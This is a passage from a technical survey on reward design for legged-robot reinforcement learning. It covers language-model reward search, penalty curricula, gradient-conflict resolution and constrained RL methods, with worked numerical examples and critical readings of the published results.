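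Five rounds with five sets of weights each still take about 26 training runs. Someone who knew which weight was wrong could divide it by 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 and get close in a single round, so the language model is useful for working out which weight to change. ERFSL's initial proposals put the terms on a similar scale, and it needed only 0.4 more rounds on average after that. A designer can do this scaling without a language model by logging the size of each term.

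### Screening rewards before training

Training takes by far the most computation of any step in these searches. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid most of it for a robot that must cross a 12-metre square with up to 20 people walking about. A language model keeps a population of eight reward functions and improves them in three stages.

| Stage | How it tests a reward | Rounds |
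|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ranks recorded runs by reward and compares the order with simple rules; no training | 10 |
| 2 | Trains a small policy for 8,000 steps | 16 |
| 3 | Trains the full policy for 10 million steps | 3 |

The first stage automates the check that Knox and colleagues applied by hand to driving rewards. The rules rank reaching the goal above making progress, and making progress above colliding. A reward scores well if it ranks the recorded runs in the same order.

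With the final reward, the robot reached its goal in 93.2% of runs and collided in 4.5%. With an existing hand-written reward, the same policy network reached the goal in 89.4% of runs and collided in 7.9%. An adaptation of Eureka succeeded in 86.7%, so a language-model search doesn't always improve on a hand-written reward. Success was 90.1% after the first stage, and most of the later gain came from the second stage.

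The savings depend on whether rewards that do well in a test that takes little compute also do well in full training. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that scores have similar distributions in all three stages, but two stages can have identical distributions and still rank rewards differently. The relevant measure is the correlation between rankings, for which they give a target (above 0.5) but no result. There is reason for caution, because EvoNav uses A2C for its small policies and PPO for the full ones, and in Booth and colleagues' gridworld the rankings for those two algorithms had a correlation of only 0.25. EvoNav's final scores show that its screening found a good reward, but they don't show whether it rejected better ones.

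A more serious problem is that the robot with the evolved reward spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% for the hand-written reward. When the simulated people behaved more predictably, the figures were 8.9% for the evolved reward and 3.1% for the hand-written one. Zhao and colleagues list these figures among the secondary metrics in their results table and do not discuss the increase. The simulated people avoid one another but ignore the robot, whereas real people would probably step aside or complain.

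In the second and third stages, the language model was given this metric along with success rate, travel time, path length and distance from people, and it ranked the rewards by overall judgement. That ranking still depends on how much intrusion an extra successful trip is worth, but the language model didn't state a number for this that the designer could check. A designer who cares about intrusion could instead set a limit on it and reject any reward whose policy exceeds that limit.

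### When the reference motion needs changing too

Some behaviours are hard to describe with any reward formula. A designer can measure whether a robot dog walks at 1 m/s, but it is much harder to specify what a bow should look like. For such behaviours, designers usually reward the policy for following a reference motion instead.

*Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the designer. The comparison used four simulated robots (a robot dog, a two-legged duck, and an ostrich and a gorilla that the language model had designed) and 19 tasks, including a sad walk, a kick and a handstand. In the paper's own method, RoboForge, the language model creates a reference motion, trains a policy to follow it and examines the result. It can then revise the motion, the reward or both, and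 train again from scratch, up to three times in all.

Fifty-seven people rated videos of the final policies from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Each person saw some of the tasks.

| Method | What the model could revise after training | Most PPO updates per task | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, in the style of Eureka | reward | 9,000 | 2.10 |
| Fixed reference motion | nothing | 3,000 | 3.60 |
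| No prescribed method | anything | 9,000 | 3.61 |
| RoboForge | motion, reward or both | 9,000 | 3.97 |

Adding a reference motion, even a fixed one, accounts for four fifths of the gap between 2.10 and 3.97. The fixed motion scored 3.60 with a third of the training, and revising it after training added 0.37. When Li and colleagues left the choice of method to the language model, it created a reference motion for 16 of the 19 tasks.

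Revision raised the duck's score from 3.30 to 4.03 but did not help the ostrich, which scored 3.99 with revision and 4.04 without. It helped most where the first motion was hard to perform. For a high-stepping walk, the language model first wrote a trot in which the robot dog lifts two feet at once, and the robot's back legs gave way under the trained policy. The model then wrote a gait that lifts one foot at a time and shifts the body's weight before each step. Both motions fit the instruction, but the second is easier to balance. Similarly, Bora's humanoid could not balance in a one-legged pose, and changing the reward did not help.

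The low rating for the reward-only method is weak evidence against reward search in general. Li and colleagues gave it two rounds with two candidates each, so that all the methods with revision had the same training limit. The original Eureka searched much more broadly and used fitness functions that came with its tasks. In Li and colleagues' study, the language model had to write its own evaluator before it began, and a faulty evaluator would skew every later revision.

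The tasks also favoured reference motions, since 12 of the 19 were gestures or stunts. On those tasks, the robot dog's average rating was 2.65 with the reward-only method and 4.56 with a fixed motion. On its two walking tasks, both methods averaged 3.00. For a robot that only has to follow speed commands, the advantage of a reference motion may therefore be much smaller than the overall ratings suggest, although on the gorilla's only walking task the reward-only method was rated 1.14 and the fixed motion 3.71.

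Li and colleagues also ran RoboForge's walking and waving policies on a 3D-printed gorilla, but they compared the methods only in simulation.

### Overfitting to the fitness measure

Every search over rewards maximises some measure of success, which can be misspecified just as a reward can. For example, an optimiser that scored policies only on falls and speed could well have chosen the one that twisted the waist of Bora's humanoid. A person adjusting weights by hand might notice the twist on video, but an automated search responds only to what its measure includes.

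A search also tends to select reward functions that scored well by chance. Suppose 16 reward functions are equally good, and chance moves the success rate of each training run up or down by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). The best of the 16 will then score, on average, about 9 points above their true average, so reporting that score overstates the result. With four candidates, the expected overstatement is about 5 points. Eureka dealt with this by retraining with several new random seeds after the search. Li and colleagues did not retrain, to keep the amount of training equal.

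New seeds remove the luck but not the faults in the measure. To find those faults, the designer needs a check that played no part in the search, such as the raters in Li and colleagues' study. The language model was never given their scores, so it could not have tuned the motions or rewards to raise them. An engineer can do something similar with less effort by holding back a few terrains and one or two measurements, such as joint angles or motor temperature, until the search has finished. If the engineer then changes the reward because of what they find, those measurements have become part of the search, and the next version needs a fresh check.

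## Keeping penalties from blocking the task

Training can fail to find the highest-scoring behaviour even when the reward weights are right. In the three-gait example with λ = 0.002, standing still earns 0.018 per step, the shuffle earns 0.077 − 0.16 = −0.083 and walking earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. Walking earns the most, so this reward isn't misspecified. But a robot can't go from standing to a full stride in one update. Its first attempts look like the shuffle, which scores worse than standing, so PPO makes them less likely and the robot ends up standing still.

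Standing still is a local optimum here: small changes to the behaviour lower the reward, although a large change would raise it. If moving at speed v takes 75 + 25v units of effort, as before, every gait slower than about 0.35 m/s earns less than standing. The robot has to cross that gap by chance during exploration. Lighter penalties narrow it. (Standing earns 0.018 in every row.)

| Share of the effort penalty applied | Shuffle | Walk | Slowest gait that beats standing |
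|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.083 | 0.80 | 0.35 m/s |
| 50% | −0.003 | 0.90 | 0.24 m/s |
| 30% | 0.029 | 0.94 | 0.18 m/s |
| 0% | 0.077 | 1.00 | any |

This suggests training with light penalties until the robot walks, then raising them to full strength. Walking still earns 0.80 under the full penalty, so a robot that has learned to walk would lose reward by stopping.

### Raising the penalties gradually

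Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used this approach to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Light penalties on torque and joint speed had led to unnatural motion, while heavy ones had made the robot stand still. The team multiplied every cost except those for the task itself by a factor that starts at 0.3. Each update raises the factor to the power 0.997, so it grows to 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. They recommend choosing the starting value by checking whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred updates.

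How fast this factor rises matters as well as its starting value. In the three-gait example, it would pass 0.37 after about 60 updates, after which the shuffle would again score below standing. A robot that had not learned a better gait than the shuffle by then would go back to standing still.

Other teams had the same problem. In *RMA* (2021), a robot trained on the full reward learned to stay in place, and the remedy was again to start with very small penalties and increase them on a fixed schedule. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues compared training with and without a schedule, using three runs of each. Without the schedule, the robot kept its penalties low but followed speed commands poorly. Its average reward was also lower, which means that training had failed to find the better behavior. The penalties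 were still needed, because a robot trained with the velocity term alone tracked its commands very well but ignored every penalty.

A schedule can also depend on the robot's progress instead of training time. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal to place its feet on a series of target spots. The penalties for wrong or broken contacts start at zero and grow with the difficulty level the robot has reached. A penalty on fast foot movement applies only after a certain level.

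Some designers cap the penalties instead. The reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 19 penalties, and the code replaces any negative sum of terms with zero before adding a survival bonus. In the three-gait example, a cap like this would raise the shuffle from −0.083 to 0, which is only 0.018 below standing. However, until the end of training, once a step's sum has reached zero, more jerkiness in that step doesn't lower the reward.

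A temporary bonus can serve a similar purpose. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that has to reach a target before time runs out. Its main reward comes at the end, so the team added a reward for exploring and removed it after a few training iterations, before it could influence the final behaviour. The robot also learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint, because walking incurs larger penalties than waiting. Waiting may well have earned the most under that reward, in which case no schedule would have fixed the problem and the reward itself had to change.

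Starting training without penalties is safest in simulation, because a physical robot could break something during that stage. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained only on forward speed tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 0.85 probability of violating its limits.

### Two stages with an automatic switch

The schedules above need somebody to choose their pace. The two-stage method of Freitag and colleagues decides for itself when to introduce the penalties. It trains on a weighted mix of the base and auxiliary rewards, that is, the task terms and the regularisers:

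r = (1 − w) × base + w × auxiliary.

1. Training begins with w = 0. The algorithm stores both parts of the reward for every step, although it uses only the base part.
2. It fits a straight line to the recent base reward. When the line stays nearly flat, learning has levelled off and the second stage begins. The base reward must also be more than 1.5 times what a random policy gets, because the line is flat before learning starts too.
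3. The algorithm raises w in a straight line from 0 to its target over 200,000 steps, in runs of one or two million.
4. At every update, it recalculates the reward of the stored steps with the current w, so that experience from the first stage remains usable.

Step 4 requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from old experience. Freitag and colleagues used two, SAC and TD3. PPO discards its experience after each update, so a PPO user can follow the same stages but can't reuse old experience. This may not matter much. When the team deleted the stored experience at the switch, training became less stable but reached similar final performance on two tasks, with two random seeds.

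Switching after 500,000 steps, after a million or at the automatic point gave similar results. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse but still better than using the full reward from the start. The speed at which w rose also made little difference.

At a weight of 0.25, success in manipulation rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a wheeled robot finding its way around obstacles, success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over several weights. The gains were largest where the penalties had kept the ordinary method from learning the task at all. On a task where a simulated finger spins an object, SAC's average score on the full reward rose from 0.44 to 0.83.

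The two-stage method did worse than the ordinary method on another finger task, turning an object to a target, with both algorithms (0.65 against 0.71 with SAC, 0.49 against 0.56 with TD3). It also scored slightly lower on two simple cube tasks that the ordinary method could already learn. With three quarters of the weight on the auxiliary terms, both methods ended near 0% success in manipulation. The penalties may have been so heavy there that doing nothing earned the most reward, in which case a schedule can't help. Each result comes from only three random seeds, so the smaller differences could be chance.

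Freitag and colleagues also cite Pathare and colleagues, who trained decision-making for trucks by adding reward terms in three stages and found the approach largely ineffective. Staging helps when the penalties interfere with exploration, which does not happen in every task.

### Promotion rules that pass a robot without the skill

Any staged method needs a rule for when to start the next stage. Freitag and colleagues also tried switching when the base reward reached a fixed threshold, but on a task with a swimming fish the robot never reached it, so the penalties were never added. Their rule of switching when the reward levels off avoids this, but it also switches when the robot is stuck at a mediocre level.

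Many training programs make this decision repeatedly, raising the speed, the terrain or the size of a movement each time the robot seems ready. Bora shows how such a rule can promote a robot that has learned nothing. Suppose a robot has to copy a motion, and the program promotes it when its joint error, averaged over all joints and all time steps, falls below a threshold τ. One joint misses its target by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. With J joints, the average error is at most

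ρe/J + ε,

so the rule accepts any miss smaller than J(τ − ε)/ρ. Take ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians, a miss that lasts for 30% of the motion and other errors of up to 0.05. The rule then accepts misses of up to 10 × 0.2/0.3 = 6.7 radians, which is more than a full turn. No joint on the robot can miss by that much, so the rule can't detect this kind of failure.

Bora found this with the simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand on one leg. The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, but this added only about 0.03 radians to the average error over ten joints and the whole motion. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07, far below the threshold. The program therefore increased the required lift seven times, each time about as soon as a built-in waiting period allowed, even though the robot kept both feet on the floor throughout. A rule against falling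 would not have caught this either, because a robot with both feet down is in little danger of falling.

Bora's remedy is to test both the largest error among the joints the motion uses and a physical outcome. For the leg lift, the raised foot must carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and reach a minimum height.

A strict rule can fail in the opposite way, by requiring something impossible. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but at half the full movement size, the reference motion reached only about 30%. Playing back the reference motion without any learning shows which thresholds are reasonable. Bora also recommends logging how often the rule refuses a promotion, because if it never has, there is no evidence that it can distinguish competent robots from incompetent ones.

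Atanassov and colleagues use a rule that is harder to satisfy by accident. A robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten contact stages in an episode and down if it completes fewer than five. In the usual setting, a stage is complete only when all four feet have held their targets for the required time, so good placement of three feet can't compensate for poor placement of the fourth.

The training code also has to save the level so that training can resume from it after an interruption. Bora's code saved the policy but not the level, so a speed target that had climbed to 1.7 m/s went back to 1.0 m/s when the next stage began and stayed there for 2,000 updates. Bora's measurements come from one simulated robot and one random seed, but the bound follows from arithmetic and applies to any average.

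### When the terms pull in opposite directions

Penalties can also hinder learning after a robot has started moving, because each update depends on all the reward terms. Each term has a gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises that term fastest. Ordinary PPO follows the gradient of the sum. Two gradients conflict if they are more than 90 degrees apart, which means that a small step along one lowers the other term.

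*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) modifies PPO to deal with these conflicts. PPO evaluates actions using a second network, which estimates the total return from each state. In the modified version, GCR-PPO, this network gives a separate estimate for every reward term, so the algorithm can measure how an action affected each one. An action might have helped speed tracking and hurt smoothness, for example. GCR-PPO scales these measurements by one common factor, which preserves the relative sizes set by the designer's weights, and calculates one gradient per term.

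It then treats task terms and regularisers differently. If a regulariser's gradient g_R conflicts with a task gradient g_T, the algorithm replaces it with

g_R − (g_R · g_T / |g_T|²) g_T,

which removes the part that opposes the task and leaves the rest. The task gradient stays as it is. Conflicts between two task terms, or between two regularisers, get symmetrical treatment, so neither has priority.

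Suppose the network has only two parameters. The task gradient is (1, 0) and the regulariser's is (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives −0.6, so they conflict. The formula gives

(−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

Ordinary PPO would move along the sum of the original gradients, (0.4, 0.8). GCR-PPO moves along (1, 0.8), which improves the task two and a half times as fast and keeps the part of the regulariser that doesn't interfere. If the regulariser's weight were twice as large, the ordinary sum would be (−0.2, 1.6), which would make the task worse, while the projected sum would be (1, 1.6), which would still improve it.

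Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with PPO on 13 simulated tasks from a standard robotics benchmark, with ten random seeds each. Total reward was higher with GCR-PPO on ten tasks and lower on three. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least ten of 13 tasks about 9% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 4.6%, which counts only wins for GCR-PPO. Two tasks account for nearly 90% of that gain. The average reward rose from 277 to 330 on a humanoid running task, and from 23.5 to 33.1 on a task where Digit, a two-legged robot, walks and moves its arms. Over the other eleven tasks, the gain averaged about 0.6%. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, did slightly but significantly worse on rough ground with GCR-PPO (36.3 against 36.8).

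The gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict between reward terms. The average number of conflicting pairs of terms during training ranged from 0.15 for a quadcopter to 31 for Digit, and its rank correlation with the gain was 0.74. Because standard benchmarks have had years of tuning for PPO, the team also built harder tasks by adding up to four style objectives, such as long strides or low energy use, to humanoid running. On these tasks, GCR-PPO gained about 80% on average, while PPO tended to end up satisfying a single term. On a throwing task with up to six added objectives, the gain was only 2.6%.

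With this method, results varied more between seeds on several tasks, and for Digit the standard deviation tripled. Training took up to 54% longer, mostly on tasks with many terms, because the number of pairs that can conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of terms. Munn and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee a policy on the Pareto front.

### Whether the designer's trade-off survives

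A schedule that raises penalties to full strength ends with the reward as written. Aractingi and colleagues started training without penalties, and the weight on power use still controlled the balance between accuracy and power. They trained policies with different weights and tested each at a commanded 1.5 m/s. As the weight rose from 0 to 4, power fell from 17.7 to 10.2 watts and the average velocity error grew from 0.079 to 0.145 m/s. They describe the loss of accuracy as slight, though the error nearly doubled. Schedules that stop short of full strength shift the balance a little. Hwangbo and colleagues, for example, end training with penalties at about 0.9 times their listed weights.

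The order of training can still decide which local optimum the robot ends up in. With λ at 0.01, standing earns slightly more (0.018) than walking (0). But a robot that already walks would have to slow down before it could stand, and at 0.5 m/s it would earn −0.51, so it will probably keep walking. The designer may be satisfied with the result, but staged training has hidden a misspecified weight, and the fault may reappear when somebody retrains the policy without the stages.

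Freitag and colleagues changed the reward itself for their wheeled robot. Their formula multiplies the base terms by 1 − w, so at w = 0.5 it would have halved the 10-point reward for reaching the goal. With SAC, collecting the auxiliary terms then yielded more reward than finishing the trip. They therefore took the goal reward out of the formula and kept it at 10 throughout. This was sensible, but it doubled the goal reward relative to the reward for driving smoothly, so any improvement it brought was not due to a better search.

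Projection goes further, because it can override the weights altogether. At the best policy for a weighted sum, no small change increases the sum, so the task gradient and the regulariser gradient are either both zero or exactly opposite. If they are opposite, GCR-PPO would remove the whole regulariser gradient and keep moving along the task gradient. With one task term and one regulariser, it can therefore stop only where no small change improves the task.

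The robot from the previous section chooses only its speed v and receives v − λv²/2. With λ = 2, the designer's reward is highest at 0.5 m/s, where the task gradient is 1 and the penalty gradient is −1. Projection removes the penalty gradient, so the robot speeds up until its motors reach their limit, and it would do the same with λ = 20. A real policy has far more parameters, so a regulariser can still affect which gait the robot learns among those that track speed equally well. But the designer has in effect given the task strict priority, so the robot can't give up a little tracking to save a lot of energy, as a weighted penalty would allow.

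In practice, the effect is weaker because gradient estimates are noisy, rewards have several task terms and training stops before it converges. The benchmark results also suggest that the distortion was small. Munn and colleagues scored policies on the original weighted sum, and those scores would have fallen if projection had moved the policies far from the designer's trade-off. On the 13 standard tasks, a version that gave the task no priority gained 4.8%, about the same as the full method's 4.6%, so most of the benefit came from resolving conflicts rather than favouring the task. Priority mattered on the harder tasks, where removing it cut the gain on humanoid running from 80% to 31% and turned a small gain on throwing into a 65% loss.

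These results are for total reward, so they don't show which terms gained and which lost. A designer who uses GCR-PPO can find out by logging each term, and can also train once more with the regularisers' weights doubled. If speed error and energy use hardly change, the weights no longer determine the trade-off.

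## Turning objectives into constraints or priorities

With a weighted sum, a designer has to convert a limit, such as a motor's rated torque, into a price for every unit of torque. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them state the limit itself. The problem is then to

maximise J(π), subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every constraint i,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the reward, J_i(π) is its expected total of cost i, such as torque or falls, and d_i is the limit on that total.

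Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) use two kinds of constraint in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. An average constraint limits the mean of a physical quantity, such as keeping foot slip to 0.1 m/s. A probabilistic constraint limits how often an event happens, such as keeping body contact to 2.5% of time steps. Training algorithms work with discounted totals, so the team divides each per-step limit by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 0.1 on the average becomes a limit of 10 on the total.

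Limiting one objective can select behaviour that no choice of weights would. In the three-gait example, if the designer drops the effort penalty and limits effort to 90, walking is ruled out because it takes 100. The shuffle, which takes 80, becomes the best gait, although no λ made it the best under the weighted sum. But if the limit applies only to the average over many runs, the robot can walk in 90% of runs and stand still in the rest. Its average effort is then 90 and its average tracking reward is 0.90, against 0.077 for the shuffle. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the best policy under constraints may have to be random in this way. If an effort of 100 burns out a motor, though, the designer has to limit effort in every run or at every step instead of on average.

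### Multipliers as learned weights

The most common training method gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it automatically. The policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − limit)).

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.

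| Measured cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 40 | +0.15 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. It can settle only where the policy exactly meets the limit, or at zero if the limit makes no difference. The policy therefore still trains on a weighted penalty, but the algorithm searches for the weight.

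This search can keep switching between policies without settling on one. In the three-gait example with an average limit of 90, walking is best when λ is below about 0.0098, and standing still is best above that. If training always found the best gait, each update with walking would raise λ by 10 times the step size, and each update with standing would lower it by 90 times the step size. The robot would walk for nine updates, stand still for one, then repeat. Averaged over training, this gives the mixture described above, but the designer deploys a single policy, which either exceeds the limit or doesn't move. A neural network changes more gradually, but Kim and colleagues still describe training with multipliers as often unstable and sensitive to its settings.

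Roy and colleagues found that training can also become unstable when the policy takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint, because the multiplier can grow so large that each update changes the policy drastically. They rescale the multipliers so that, together with the weight on the task, they add up to 1. When several constraints are violated, the rescaling leaves almost no weight on the task, so they also make success at the task a constraint with its own multiplier.

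They developed the method for video-game characters, after an experiment on how hard it is to find penalty weights by search. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With the marker requirement alone, many of the seven weights gave good results. With two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations did, and with all three, none of 343 did. Trying more closely spaced weights might have turned up a good combination, but few designers could train that many policies.

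The same method can set the weights on preferences about style. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (2019) turns preferences about behaviour, such as staying close to a demonstration, into constraints, on the grounds that a preference can become more or less useful as the agent improves, so a fixed weight is unlikely to suit all of training. Sandy Huang, Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues generalise the link between constraints and weights in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, which treats reward and costs as separate objectives and learns weights that keep the costs within their limits.

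### Barriers

A barrier method adds a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. For each constraint, the algorithm adds

log(d − J_i) / t

to the objective, where t controls how sharply the penalty rises. The pull away from the limit is 1 / (t × (d − J_i)). With t at 100 and a limit of 25, it is 0.001 at a cost of 15, 0.01 at 24 and 0.1 at 24.9. A constraint that the policy satisfies comfortably therefore has almost no effect on training.

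The logarithm doesn't exist beyond the limit, and an untrained robot breaks most of its limits. Kim and colleagues therefore loosen each limit temporarily to

max(d, J_i + αd),

with α at 0.02. If the cost is 60 and the limit is 25, the temporary limit is 60.5. The policy is then close to a steep barrier, which pushes its cost down, and the temporary limit follows. Once the cost falls below 24.5, the real limit applies.

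A simpler penalty that applies only above the limit does not reward the policy for keeping a margin. When the team trained a robot with this penalty, it ended exactly at the limit on four constraints, including foot slip. When trained with the barrier, the robot stayed inside all four limits, used slightly less torque and crossed rough terrain slightly better.

### Three reward terms and eleven constraints

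Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for following the velocity command, low torque and smooth actions. They turned the other requirements into 11 constraints. Six limit how often something goes wrong, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or a foot missing the timing of the gait. The other five limit the average of a quantity, such as foot slip or unwanted body movement.

They trained seven simulated robots with masses from 11 to 135 kg, six with four legs and one, Atlas, with two. Only the torque reward's weight changed between robots, although its listed values span a factor of 30. All seven policies met all their limits in simulation. The team then ran policies on two physical robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. In 25 minutes of outdoor data, on average, each of Raibo's joints was outside its permitted position range 0.7% of the time, and outside its speed and torque ranges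 less often. The limit for each type of violation was 2.5%.

To test whether constraints transfer better than weights, the team also tuned a 12-term reward for Raibo. They then used each specification to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, changing only the torque weight, which was adjusted automatically. With the 12-term reward, ANYmal C followed commands much less accurately and held its hips far from the normal posture. The reward penalized this posture, but on the heavier robot the penalty was too small relative to the other terms. With constraints, ANYmal C kept the normal posture and followed commands about as well as Raibo had.

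On Raibo, the 12-term reward gave better tracking, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498. The team traced this to the form of the tracking term. When they replaced their squared penalty with an exponential and adjusted the weights, the error fell to 0.367. It was still 0.547 on ANYmal C, so tracking worsened in the transfer even with constraints.

Kim and colleagues also worked through a small design problem both ways. A simulated robot rewarded only for forward speed and low torque touched the ground with its body, slipped and did not trot. They fixed these faults one at a time, training a new policy each time.

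| Fault | Penalty weights tried | Limit set |
|---|---|---|
| Body contact | 1; 100; 10,000 | 2.5% of steps |
| Foot slip | 1; 100; 10,000; 1,000 | average of 0.1 m/s |
| Wrong gait timing | 100; 10,000 | 2.5% mismatch |
| **Training rounds** | **9** | **3** |

Both robots ended up trotting without body contact. The one with constraints slipped less (0.09 m/s against 0.12) and kept more of its speed reward (0.92 against 0.87).

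The count of nine against three is weak evidence because it comes from a single scenario, worked through by the people who developed the constrained method, and because the penalty weights started far too low. Logging the size of each term would have given better starting weights. The interference between terms is more informative. A slip weight of 10,000 cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, and slip rose again once the team began penalising the gait. Under the constrained method, adding a gait limit also increased slip, from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, but slip stayed under its limit of 0.1 m/s, so the team didn't have to retune it.

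### Losing future reward for breaking a limit

Both multipliers and barriers need an estimate of every future cost, which means extra networks or extra outputs on a shared one. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid this by building constraints into the end-of-run rule. CaT stands for "constraints as terminations". Whenever a robot breaks a limit, the algorithm treats the run as having ended with some probability δ, although the simulation itself continues:

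δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of p_i × min(1, excess_i / largest recent excess_i).

Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton metres, the largest recent excess in any simulated robot is 1 and p is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 then gives δ = 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of its reward for this step and every later one. Repeated violations compound, so with γ at 0.99 and a steady reward, a δ of 0.05 on every step leaves the robot with about a sixth of the return it would get without violations. As the robots improve, the largest recent excess shrinks, so the same violation takes away a larger share of the reward.

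The rewards must not be negative. Otherwise the robot could avoid future losses by ending the run, like the robot that threw itself down to avoid penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) lists later studies that used CaT for vision-based walking and pushing objects, and notes that none of them examined how the terminations interact with the reward terms.

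Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraint terms for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They fixed p at 1 for collisions and hard footfalls, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the rest. When they set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never gets any reward. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) also uses terminations to enforce limits, including those on motor current and landing speed, and phases them in to avoid this problem.

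The physical Solo-12 was then tested on a slope, a platform about as high as its body, and stairs approached from both the front and the side. Each version made 160 attempts. External cameras supplied the robot's position on the course.

| Version | Successful attempts | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
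| Speed tracking as a reward, style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

In the first two versions, the limits on style, such as keeping the body level, applied only on flat ground. When they applied everywhere, the robot struggled because it can't climb a platform without tilting.

Turning the task into a constraint raised success mostly on the sideways stairs, which the robot with a tracking reward often did not attempt to climb. Success there rose from 42.5% to 85%. The change also tripled the time spent above the torque limit. CaT still trades speed against torque, at a rate that now depends on p and on how much future reward the robot could lose.

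### A task with no reward at all

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) went further and set the reward to zero. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from arbitrary poses. Twelve constraints required the leg joints to be within 0.001 radians or metres of their targets at the end of the run. Others ruled out falling, body contact and fast leg swings, and required the body to finish level. The policy trains only on the constraints, so their multipliers become the weights of an ordinary reward, and the algorithm sets those weights.

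In simulation, five handwritten rewards all failed to get the robot into its target pose, but a version with only the pose and fall constraints succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues don't rule out that another reward could work. On the physical robot, the policy with all the constraints stood up from all 19 poses they tried, including nine not in the simulated test.

Some of these constraints are targets that the robot approaches but never meets. The permitted rate of body contact was zero, but contact occurred in 0.6% of the measurements in simulation. The measured rate can never be below a limit of zero, so the multiplier can rise but not fall. Adding a constraint can also make an unconstrained quantity worse. When the team added the limit on body contact, the fastest leg swing rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second, then fell to 1.1 once they limited swing as well.

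Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a poor fit for a task such as walking as fast as possible, because a constraint does not reward exceeding its target. Whether the method works also depends on the algorithm. CaT and a version of PPO with multipliers both failed to learn the standing task. In a smaller test with a pendulum, both failed when the constraint applied only to the last step, which suggests that they need more frequent feedback.

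### Weights that change from step to step

A multiplier needs several updates to climb, and the robot can break the limit in the meantime. In simulation this hardly matters, but a heavy robot learning on real ground may fall. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* presents a method called ROGER that recalculates the weights at every time step from how close the robot is to its limits. The weight on the task is 1 − Δ, where

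Δ = min(1, Σ (penalty_i / limit_i)²),

and the penalties share the remaining weight Δ. With limits of 10 degrees on roll and pitch, a roll of 5 degrees gives Δ = 0.25, so the task keeps three quarters of the weight. A roll of 8 degrees with a pitch of 6 gives Δ = 1, and the task has no weight at all, although neither angle has reached its limit. (The method uses a cautious estimate of each angle that allows for random exploration.)

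A physical Unitree B1, a four-legged robot weighing 60 kg, learned to walk from scratch with ROGER in just under an hour. It completed five such trials without a fall and reached 0.3 m/s, taking short steps and barely lifting its feet. In simulation, the robot reached 0.6 m/s with ROGER after longer training. With a carefully tuned fixed penalty, violations were about as rare as with ROGER, but the robot reached only about 0.3 m/s. A method with multipliers let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees.

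The formula reduces the task's weight long before the robot reaches a limit, so it works best if the ideal behaviour incurs almost no penalty. That is plausible for tilt but not for torque, because every step requires some torque. On a simulated hopping robot, ROGER still cut torque by more than half compared with the default reward, but it no longer reliably prevented falls.

### Energy limits on a humanoid

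Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, with one constraint that limited energy use and another that kept its gait symmetrical. They report that the physical robot used 2.3 times less energy than when trained using PPO with energy penalties in the reward, and about six times less than with a conventional controller that plans movements from a model. Of the four constrained algorithms they compared, PPO with multipliers gave the lowest energy use and converged stably. They used far fewer constraints than Kim and colleagues did.

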